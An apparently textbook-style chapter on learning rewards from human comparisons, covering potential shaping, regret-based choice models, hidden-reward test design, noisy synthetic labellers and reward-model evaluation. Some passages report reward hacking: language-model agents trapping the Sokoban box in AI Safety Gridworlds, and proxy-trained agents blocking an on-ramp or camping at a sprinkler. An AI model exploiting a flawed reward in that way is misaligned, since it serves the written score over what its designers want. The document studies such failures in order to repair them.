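Two reward functions can also differ from step to step and still have the same best policies. *Potential shaping* is a way to construct such pairs. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state, and set it to zero in states where the run ends. The shaped reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

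$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a run of $n$ steps, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle term is zero if the run ends at $s_n$, and it approaches zero if the run never ends and $\gamma$ is less than 1. Either way, the return of every run from the same starting state changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence where it starts, so this change doesn't affect which policy is best.

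Suppose the parcel robot's potential is 3 while it carries a parcel and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. It now earns 3 for picking up a parcel and 2 − 3 = −1 for delivering it. The total is still 2, but the first reward comes sooner, which can make the task easier to learn. If the robot drops the parcel, it loses the 3 points. Without this deduction, it could earn unlimited points by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same parcel.

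*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes to a reward function that are safe in general. Any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless something more is known about the environment. The paper traces some well-known bugs to added rewards that are not potential shaping.

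Comparing two complete runs that start in the same state cannot reveal shaping, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount. Shaping can affect comparisons between clips cut from the middle of runs, because it adds the potential at the end of a clip to that clip's return and subtracts the potential at the start.

Skalse and colleagues proved that an unlimited supply of noisy clip comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step exactly, including the constant. This is consistent with the earlier result about constant shifts because their proof allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, even between a single step and an empty clip. An extra 5 points per step would raise the longer clip's total by more than the shorter clip's, so it would affect such a comparison.

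A learned reward may therefore look quite different from the true reward and still be just as good for training. Any measure of the distance between the two has to take this into account. The learned reward may even be better for training. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit to behaviour that usually came before a high reward.

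### Do people add up rewards?

Everything so far has assumed that people judge a clip by the total reward in it. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how much the agent lost by not acting as well as it could have. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

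$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\right)$$

A clip's regret is the best return available at its start, minus the sum of what the agent earned during the clip and the most it can still earn afterwards. The probability of choosing one clip over another is a logistic function of the difference in their regrets.

Suppose the parcel robot has time for two more deliveries, worth 2 points each. In one clip it drives straight towards the first address, and in another it spins in the hall until only one delivery is still possible. Neither clip contains any reward, so the summed-reward model predicts that the labeller will choose each with probability 0.5. The first clip has a regret of 4 − (0 + 4) = 0, and the second 4 − (0 + 2) = 2. The regret model therefore predicts that the labeller will choose the first with probability 0.881, which seems much more plausible.

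When outcomes depend partly on chance, the regret model compares each action's expected return with that of the best action. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. The summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the winning clip, and some people probably would.

Knox and colleagues call a model of choice *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons generated by it are always enough to learn a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it was optimal, so the clips that beat or tie with all others show which actions are best in each state. They also prove that the summed-reward model can fail to be identifiable when labellers never make mistakes, when runs vary in length, or when clips last a single step and the discount factor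 is unknown. The proof for the regret model assumes that people judge by regret, so it isn't evidence that they do.

For that, Knox and colleagues collected choices from people recruited online. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep cost \$50 and each move usually cost a dollar or two. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. They measured how well each model predicted choices that it had not been fitted to:

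| Model of choice | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model, but neither did especially well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means that it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the summed-reward model and 0.50 for a coin flip. The participants had been taught the exact rewards and had practised the task, which may have helped them recognise good decisions.

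The regret model also did better when the researchers used these choices to learn a reward. With fewer than about a hundred comparisons, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models reliably did well. However, some of the comparisons had been collected specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them that model produced a policy worse than random driving.

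People's judgements of a clip may differ from a simple sum over its steps in other ways. A crash lasting a fraction of a second can outweigh the rest of the clip, and earlier steps can change how people judge a later one. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) let the reward for each step depend on earlier steps and weighted some steps more than others in the total. They trained agents on existing recordings of behaviour, using the same human labels for each reward model. The table shows average scores, with success rates for the robot arm.

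| Tasks | Trained on the true reward | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a four-legged robot through a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

The gain was large in the mazes and small with the robot arm, where the standard model did better on one of the four tasks. An older kind of network that also used earlier steps, but did not weight them, averaged only 24.3 in the mazes, so using earlier steps was not enough by itself to explain the improvement there.

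Using the wrong model of how people choose can do harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses the same problem for rewards inferred from demonstrations, and cites experiments in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the reward. Even so, there is a good case for using the summed-reward model most of the time.

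One practical reason is that calculating regret requires the best possible return from each state, which means solving the task again every time the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to avoid this, but their reward had only six features, and the fitting was slower and less stable. The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise the best behaviour, which is unlikely on a task they barely understand.

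The two models also make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of a task that involves no randomness. Complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the choice between the two models doesn't affect the usual reward model for language.

Even where the models differ, using the wrong one may do little damage. If nothing is left to chance, the negative regret of a single step is

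$$r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

This is the true reward with potential shaping, where the potential is $V^*$. If people choose by regret and researchers fit a summed-reward model, the model can learn this shaped reward, which has the same best policies as the original. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake in detail. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests this may be why the summed-reward model recovered good rewards even from people trained to choose by regret.

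The constant shift can still cause trouble, as with the agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Under the shaped reward, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2, so going back and forth loses an average of 1 point per step. If the fitted model is more than 1 point too high on every step, the agent will gain by never finishing. The summed-reward model is a reasonable default for tasks with runs of fixed length. A test with the usual synthetic labeller can't show whether this model describes people correctly, because that labeller chooses by summed reward, as the model assumes.

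## Building a test task with a hidden reward

Even a synthetic labeller that chooses differently from people can show whether the rest of the method works. It makes sense to get the method working this way first and bring in people afterwards. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a task with a known reward.
2. Hide the reward from the agent, and remove anything else that gives it away.
3. Write a synthetic labeller that answers comparisons using the true reward.
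4. Run controls: an agent trained on the true reward, an agent trained on a constant reward, and a random policy.
5. Replace the synthetic labeller with people.
6. Teach the agent a behaviour that has no written reward.

Christiano and colleagues followed nearly all of these steps in 2017. Later researchers have made the synthetic labeller less perfect or let the agent see a slightly wrong written reward.

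### Choosing a task

The task needs an existing reward that measures success well, such as the score in an Atari game. Ibarz and colleagues also liked Atari games because they are varied and hard enough to need a neural network. But a harder task isn't always a better test. If an agent fails at a game where points are rare, the reward model may be at fault, or the agent may never have come across any points. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) avoided this ambiguity in its benchmark by using robot tasks with frequent rewards. It also gave the agent readings from the robot's body, so that the agent didn't have to learn to interpret camera images at the same time.

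The labeller must be able to see whatever the reward depends on. The 2017 experiments used simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of environments. Gym's rewards for these robots include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Torque is not visible in a video, so two clips that look the same may have different rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed this penalty from the true reward.

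### Closing the leaks

Even if the experimenter withholds the reward, the rule for ending a run may reveal part of it. In some of Gym's robot tasks, a run ends as soon as the robot falls over. Suppose the parcel robot's run ends if it falls down the stairs, and its untrained reward model predicts 0.1 for every step. A robot that falls after 20 steps gets a total of 2, and one that stays upstairs for 200 steps gets 20. The agent will learn to avoid the stairs before anybody has compared any clips, and the experimenter may wrongly credit the comparisons.

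Christiano and colleagues removed this leak by eliminating variable-length runs. When a robot fell, the run continued, but the true reward now included a penalty for being in that position, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, the researchers stopped signalling to the agent when it lost a life or the game ended. The game still restarted, but the agent trained as if it were playing one endless game.

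Atari games display the score on screen, so a reward model could learn to read the number and ignore the play. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black background in all seven games. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Such changes alter the task slightly, so any agent trained on the true reward for comparison should train on the changed version too.

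Researchers can leak the reward by using it to choose settings. Picking a learning rate because it gave the highest true return uses information that nobody would have on a real task. Christiano and colleagues mostly kept reinforcement learning settings that already worked on ordinary tasks. For the robots, they adjusted only the setting that encourages the agent to explore. Lee and colleagues instead tuned every algorithm separately for each task. This makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but the results probably overstate how well each would do on a task without a score.

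### The synthetic labeller and the controls

The simplest synthetic labeller is a few lines of code that add up the true reward in each of two clips and compare the totals. The totals have to include any penalty that replaced a leak. The labeller in the 2017 experiments counted the end of a game as a penalty in every game but Pong.

The results are hard to interpret without controls. An agent trained on the true reward, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, shows roughly how well the method could do, though an agent trained on a learned reward can score higher because a learned reward is sometimes easier to learn from. A random policy shows what an agent scores without learning anything. If random play scores 180, a score of 200 is only a small improvement. Ibarz and colleagues scaled each game's results so that 0 was the return of a random policy and 1 was the best return that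 any of their agents achieved.

A reward that is the same at every step contains no information about the task. If an agent trained on this constant reward still does well, as happens on some standard tasks, the environment itself is leaking information about the task. This control can catch leaks that nobody thought to look for. Christiano and colleagues removed the leaks they knew of but did not report a run with a constant reward.

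A method that uses anything besides comparisons needs a further control, an agent trained without the comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues gave their agents demonstrations as well as comparisons, so they also trained agents that only imitated the demonstrations. The agents that used both did better than the imitators in most of the nine games. In Private Eye they did much worse, unless the researchers also used the demonstrations to generate preference labels.

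### The 2017 results on simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a robot had to move to the right: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant". In another, an arm had to reach a target. In the last two, a cart had to balance either one pendulum or two linked ones. For each task, the researchers trained separate agents on 700 human comparisons, on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, and on the true reward.

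With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although training was less stable and the results varied more. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. On some tasks they were equally efficient, and on others only half as efficient, so people would have needed about twice as many comparisons for the same result. The evidence for human labels is weaker than for synthetic ones, because the researchers did only one run per task with human labels but averaged five runs for every other condition. They also ran short of time, so one of them labelled the clips for the cheetah and the arm.

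On the ant task, human labels worked considerably better than synthetic ones. The researchers told the contractors to prefer the clip in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less than the instruction did. The idea of putting posture first came from the researchers, so the result doesn't show that the contractors' own understanding of the task was a better guide than the formula.

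Other instructions were also quite detailed. For the arm, labellers had to prefer a clip in which it stayed at an intermediate distance from the target over one in which it was near for a while and then far. A penalty on the square of the distance gives the same preference, since distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 0 + 4 = 4, while distances of 1 and 1 give 1 + 1 = 2. The labellers never saw a formula, but some of their instructions nearly described one. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from people who apply a stated standard to short videos, but on a real task somebody would first have to work out the standard.

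### The 2017 results on Atari games

For the seven Atari games, which were harder, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons per game and trained the agents for 50 million steps. The paper lists 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the same numbers as for the robots. This is probably a mistake, because the paper later describes results with 3,300 synthetic labels and uses 5,500 in its ablations. The table compares agents trained on synthetic labels with agents trained on the true reward.

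| Game | Result with synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to the true reward with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Eventually came near the true reward, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders | Never matched the true reward, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never matched the true reward, but scored 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Had difficulty learning, as did the agent trained on the true reward |

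On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, so 5,500 human comparisons would match about 3,300 synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that human labels were less effective because people made mistakes and different contractors on the same run judged by different standards. They also point to contractors' uneven work rates, which meant that many labels could come from a short period when the agent was doing much the same thing.

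Qbert and Enduro were exceptions. With human labels, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were hard to follow. In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent moving at random rarely does, so the agent trained on the true reward had little to learn from. The human labellers preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, so the agent trained on their labels got useful feedback much earlier.

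By the strict definition, these preferences were not generated by the true reward. A labeller who followed the score exactly would have called two clips a tie if neither showed any overtaking. The agent did better because its labellers departed from the score in a helpful way. A comparison between human and synthetic labels therefore doesn't measure only human error.

The hidden score also helped the researchers see what went wrong when they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned only part of the true reward. It learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

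### Behaviours with no written reward

In the last step, the researchers kept the same settings and chose new goals. Besides the backflips, they taught the cheetah robot to run forward on one leg, using 800 comparisons and less than an hour of labelling. The Enduro agent that kept level with other cars needed about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. Keeping the settings fixed mattered because the researchers no longer had a true reward that could reveal a bad choice of settings. If they had needed to adjust the method for each new behaviour, the earlier tests would have been weak evidence of how it works in practice.

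Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to write a reward for these behaviours. However, in *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of human labels against a hand-written backflip reward that they credit to the 2017 paper. They asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to compare clips, and told them only that the goal was to train an agent to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with the written reward, while random answers would have disagreed about half the time. Some of these disagreements may have reflected different opinions about what makes a good backflip.

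### Synthetic labellers that make mistakes

If real labels can be this unreliable, then a method that works with a perfect labeller may fail with people. Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref to test for this. They started with a perfect synthetic labeller and added one human weakness at a time. Their labellers can weight the steps of a clip unequally and choose with some randomness. For a clip of $H$ steps, the weighted total is

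$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

and the choice follows the Bradley-Terry model with an added factor $\beta$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G_A - G_B)\big)$$

$\beta$ controls how reliable the labeller is. At $\beta = 0$ the labeller chooses either clip with equal probability, and as $\beta$ increases, the probability of choosing the clip with the higher total approaches 1. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in direct preference optimisation. All steps count equally when $\gamma = 1$, but later steps count more when $\gamma < 1$. The table gives the rules and settings.

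| Labeller | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always chooses the higher total | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Noisy | Chooses with the probability above | $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Short-sighted | Always chooses the higher weighted total | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Mistaken | Chooses the higher total, then reverses 10% of its answers | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold | $\max(R_A, R_B) < \delta$ |
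| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the totals are close | $\lvert R_A - R_B\rvert < \delta$ |

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the unweighted totals. Suppose the parcel robot delivers a parcel at step 10 of a 50-step clip and breaks a vase at step 50. The true total is 2 − 1 = 1. For the short-sighted labeller, the delivery is worth $2 \times 0.9^{40} \approx 0.03$ and the broken vase still counts as −1, so the weighted total is about −0.97 and this labeller would prefer a clip in which nothing happens.

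The noisy labeller makes fewer errors as the gap between two clips' total rewards grows, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It picks the wrong clip 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5, 5% of the time when the gap is 3, and almost never when the gap is 10. The mistaken labeller is wrong 10% of the time whatever the gap, so its errors don't fit the model.

The threshold $\delta$ can't be the same for every task, because some tasks have much larger rewards than others. Lee and colleagues therefore tied it to the agent's current performance:

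$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

where $T$ is the length of a full run and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's average return. If the agent averages 400 over 1,000 steps, a typical 50-step clip is worth 20, and the threshold is 2. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so a clip that would have earned an answer early in training may not earn one later.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE first has the agent explore without any reward, so that the first clips are more varied. It also keeps the agent's old experience and recalculates the rewards for that experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, especially those with the robot arm. Both algorithms generally did well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent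 labellers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones.

Cheng and colleagues later reported PEBBLE's results in numbers. The first two columns show total true reward, and the last two show success rates.

| Labeller | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Using a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Indifferent | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
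| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistaken, 30% of answers | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

With the original 10% mistake rate, PEBBLE scored 749 on two-legged walking and pressed the button 93% of the time. Performance dropped at 30% even though those runs had twice as many labels.

Surprisingly, PEBBLE did better on several tasks when the labeller sometimes did not choose between two clips. This is possibly because the perfect labeller picks one even when the clips differ by a tiny amount, and the reward model is then trained as if that difference mattered. The gaps in the table are uncertain because they come from five runs that varied widely. For example, the success rate with the hammer and the perfect labeller was 37%, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. But Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in ten runs of the four-legged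 robot. Their result supports giving human labellers a "tie" button.

B-Pref also casts doubt on a standard defence against labelling mistakes, which is to assume that some answers are wrong. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that 10% of answers were random. Lee and colleagues tried a similar adjustment, replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, and found that it barely helped when the labeller made mistakes. Cheng and colleagues also found little benefit from softening the labels when 30% were wrong.

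Their own method, RIME, checks each label against the reward model's prediction. It sets aside labels to which the model assigns a very low probability and reverses those with a loss above $3\ln 10$, meaning the model gave the labeller's choice a probability below one in a thousand. With 30% of labels wrong, this raised the score for two-legged walking from 431 to 741 and the success rate for pressing the button from 22% to 80%. In the backflip experiment, RIME learned to do repeated backflips from 100 of the students' comparisons and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the reward model is confidently wrong, however, RIME may reject the labels that would have corrected it. To reduce this risk, RIME trains the reward model on a measure of exploration before the first labels arrive and rejects fewer labels early on.

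A benchmark like B-Pref is also useful for testing ways to collect comparisons. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty beat random choice. Ibarz and colleagues did not find this advantage on Atari. Asking more questions early in training made little difference on most B-Pref tasks.

### Letting the agent see a flawed reward

So far, the agent has had no written reward. In practice, someone has often written one that is mostly right. To test whether human feedback can correct the errors in such a reward, researchers give the agent a flawed reward and keep the true one hidden.

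*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small tasks of this kind. Each has a reward function that the agent can observe and a hidden *performance function* that measures what the designers wanted. In one task, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's direct path to a goal. The visible reward doesn't depend on what happens to the box, but the hidden function subtracts points if the agent pushes it into a corner, where it is stuck for good.

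*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports both scores for language model agents on these tasks. On the Sokoban task, the agents averaged 32.3 on the visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden one. The gap was between 9 and 10 points in each of five sets of runs, which suggests that the agents regularly made the same move penalized by the hidden reward.

When the agent is a language model, the task description can also give away the hidden goal. In one gridworld, the agent can pick up an object that earns 5 visible points but randomises 90% of its later actions. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) calls this object an "item" in the agent's instructions, which mention neither safety nor the loss of control. If the instructions had called it a dangerous drug, a language model might have avoided it without learning from experience.

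*AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledges that these tests can seem unfair, because the agent never observes the function used to score it. Comparisons can remove this unfairness. The labeller answers them according to the hidden function, so the agent can learn from the answers where the visible reward is wrong.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests its method on four tasks, each with a flawed written reward, called a *proxy reward*.

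| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules even when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Driving a group of cars onto a highway | Rewards average speed and not commuting time | Blocks the on-ramp so that cars already on the highway can go faster |
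| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

As a further control, the researchers have to train an agent on the proxy reward alone and check that it goes wrong, because otherwise there is nothing to repair. In the gridworld, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to start the agent from random settings, because it didn't exploit the sprinkler when it started from a policy that already watered some tomatoes.

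Their method keeps the proxy reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

In each round, the researchers train an agent on the corrected reward and compare its runs with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Suppose the parcel robot's proxy reward is 2 per parcel, with no penalty for broken vases. The reference policy delivers four parcels and breaks nothing, for a proxy return of 8, while the trained agent delivers seven and breaks eight vases, for a proxy return of 14. The true reward also subtracts 1 per broken vase, so the true returns are 8 and 14 − 8 = 6, and the labeller prefers the reference run.

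The correction could fix this ranking by raising the reward for the careful run or lowering it for the destructive one. Lowering it is usually right, since people who write flawed rewards more often forget a penalty than a benefit. The loss therefore has two extra terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\text{preferred run})^2\right]$$

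$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $g$ of a run is the total correction over that run. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages any change to runs that the proxy reward already ranks correctly. The $\lambda_2$ term discourages raising the reward of a preferred run, so the correction applies mainly to the rejected run. Both terms weaken as the proxy reward agrees with more of the labels, which allows the correction to fix other kinds of flaw.

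On three of the tasks, the synthetic labeller compared whole runs rather than short clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose whole runs because there is evidence that people don't judge clips by summed reward, and they argue that this problem matters less for whole runs. But comparing whole runs makes it harder for the model to learn which step was responsible for a choice. On the insulin task, where a run lasts 5,760 steps, they had to split each run into three parts to save memory. Each round needed 361 comparisons for the gridworld and the traffic task, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for lockdowns, far more than most researchers could collect from people.

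Within these budgets, the method's average over three runs matched or beat that of every alternative on all four tasks. The method also outperformed the reference policy each time, so the agent wasn't just copying that policy. A random reference policy worked about as well, presumably because its runs still provided a contrast to the agent's mistakes.

The gridworld results help explain why some of the alternatives failed. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward model trained from scratch had learned to give a reward every time the agent entered a square with a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit, so the agent stayed at one tomato. A similar correction method, which Cao and colleagues had used successfully on robot tasks, failed because it compared only the agent's own runs. The agent headed for the sprinkler in all of them, so the model learned to reward the few tomatoes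 along the way and learned nothing about the rest.

On the insulin task, the researchers trained a new agent on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repairs, and its performance eventually got worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the size of the network and other settings, for both their own method and the alternatives, using comparisons that included runs by an agent trained on the true reward. Their claim that the method never used privileged access to the true reward is therefore not quite right. Anyone repairing a real reward would have no agent trained on the true one, and would have to choose these settings some other way.

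## Measuring whether the true reward was recovered

At the end of a test, the experimenter has a reward model, an agent trained on it, and the true reward, which no longer has to stay hidden. There are several ways to judge the reward model, and they sometimes give conflicting results. Counting the model's correct predictions takes seconds, while training another agent can take days, but the slower check isn't always more informative.

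### Agreement with comparisons

The easiest measure to compute is accuracy on held-out comparisons. The experimenter keeps some labels out of training and counts how often the reward model gives the higher return to the clip that the labeller chose. Random guessing scores 50%. Labelling errors often keep the best possible score below 100%. If a labeller reverses 10% of the answers, even the true reward predicts only 90% of them.

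The cross-entropy loss has a similar limit. A tie adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to the total loss however good the model is, so if half the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.35. Ibarz and colleagues compared the training loss with this minimum in nine Atari games. Enduro had the worst result, with a loss more than four times the minimum, yet the agent outscored the human expert. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the synthetic labeller still prefers the higher-scoring one. The model never learned to distinguish such clips, but it did learn to penalize crashes, which was enough for the agent to play well.

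High accuracy can mislead too. Suppose the parcel robot rarely goes near the vases early in training, and a broken vase decides only 20 of 1,000 held-out comparisons. A reward model that counts parcels correctly and ignores vases can still get 98% right. An agent trained on it then learns to take short cuts through the vases, and the model does much worse on clips of this behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to test sets in general, because a test set checks the model on one distribution of behaviour and optimising the reward changes that distribution.

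The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, and it works for any reward function, whether learned or written by hand. The experimenter takes pairs of runs that a person has compared and computes each run's return under the reward function. If $P$ pairs have the same order under both, $Q$ have opposite orders, $X$ are ties only under the reward function and $Y$ are ties only for the person, then

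$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

Suppose a person has compared ten pairs of parcel runs without calling any a tie. A reward function that ranks seven pairs the same way, reverses two and ties one has a TAC of $5/\sqrt{10 \times 9} = 0.53$. Without any ties, the formula reduces to twice the accuracy minus one, so a TAC of 0.8 is the same as 90% accuracy. Like accuracy, TAC therefore has the weakness of depending on which runs are in the set.

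TAC is useful for discarding bad reward functions before training agents on them. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write candidate reward functions for a racing game. Training a full-strength agent for this game takes about ten days on one high-end processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so they trained agents only on the candidates with the highest TAC. The comparisons came from a model that watched videos of agents from earlier rounds. The first round had no earlier agents, so there were no comparisons for computing TAC. Each later round added one comparison per pair of trained agents, or only ten for five agents.

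Ten comparisons are far too few for a precise estimate. A reward function that ranks 80% of all pairs correctly has a true TAC of 0.6. An estimate from 15 random pairs is typically off by about 0.2, and one from 148 pairs by about 0.07. Distinguishing a TAC of 0.6 from one of 0.5 therefore takes hundreds of comparisons.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) helps people write rewards. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs with the researcher's choices. All participants could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the TAC.

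Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. The 20% also had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what we would see if one person's reward function always worked and the other four never did.

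Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise agreement directly. Gradient descent can't use TAC itself, because the score jumps whenever two runs swap places. They replaced the jump with a smooth curve:

$$L = 1 - \text{mean}\left[y \tanh\big(\alpha(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. With this loss, a label that contradicts the model by a wide margin has almost no effect on the weights, whereas under cross-entropy it has a larger effect than any other label.

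The choice of loss mattered a good deal in the racing game. The researchers fitted a single weight, the reward for progress along the track, to 1,429 comparisons of lap times. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 because the comparisons that the model predicted wrongly cancelled out those it predicted correctly. The new loss gave a weight of 7.0 and cut the average lap from 277.7 to 270.7 seconds.

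The new loss made little difference for the one-legged hopping robot, where the reward models learned from people's ratings. Agents averaged a true return of 1,011 with the new loss and 991 with cross-entropy, both far below the 2,540 averaged by agents trained on the true reward.

### The return of a trained agent

Most researchers report the true return of an agent trained on the learned reward. The raw number means little without the controls, so it helps to scale it between a random policy and an agent trained on the true reward:

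$$\text{scaled return} = \frac{J(\text{learned}) - J(\text{random})}{J(\text{true}) - J(\text{random})}$$

$J$ is the average true return. The parcel robot trained on a reward model that ignored vases earned 10, and the one trained on the true reward earned 15. If a random policy delivers nothing and breaks five vases, it earns −5, so the first robot's scaled return is (10 + 5)/(15 + 5) = 0.75.

The result can exceed 1 when an agent trained on a learned reward outscores one trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agent's scores with published scores for a similar agent trained on the true reward. Their agent scored higher in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500), but far lower in Seaquest (500 against 12,400).

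This measure checks the behaviour that the learned reward produces, which is what most people care about. But *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) argues that a good reward model can score badly if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and that a bad one can score well if its mistakes don't matter in the environment where the agent was tested.

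They give an example with three states, to which we can add some numbers. Suppose an agent chooses among states A, B and C, and the reward depends only on the state it enters:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

The agent goes to A and earns 3, the most available. A random choice earns 2 on average, so the scaled return is 1, the maximum. Then A closes. The agent goes to C and earns 1, although B would have earned 2 and a random choice between them 1.5 on average. The scaled return is (1 − 1.5)/(2 − 1.5) = −1. The reward model was equally wrong before A closed, but the error did not show in the agent's behaviour.

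### EPIC: comparing two reward functions directly

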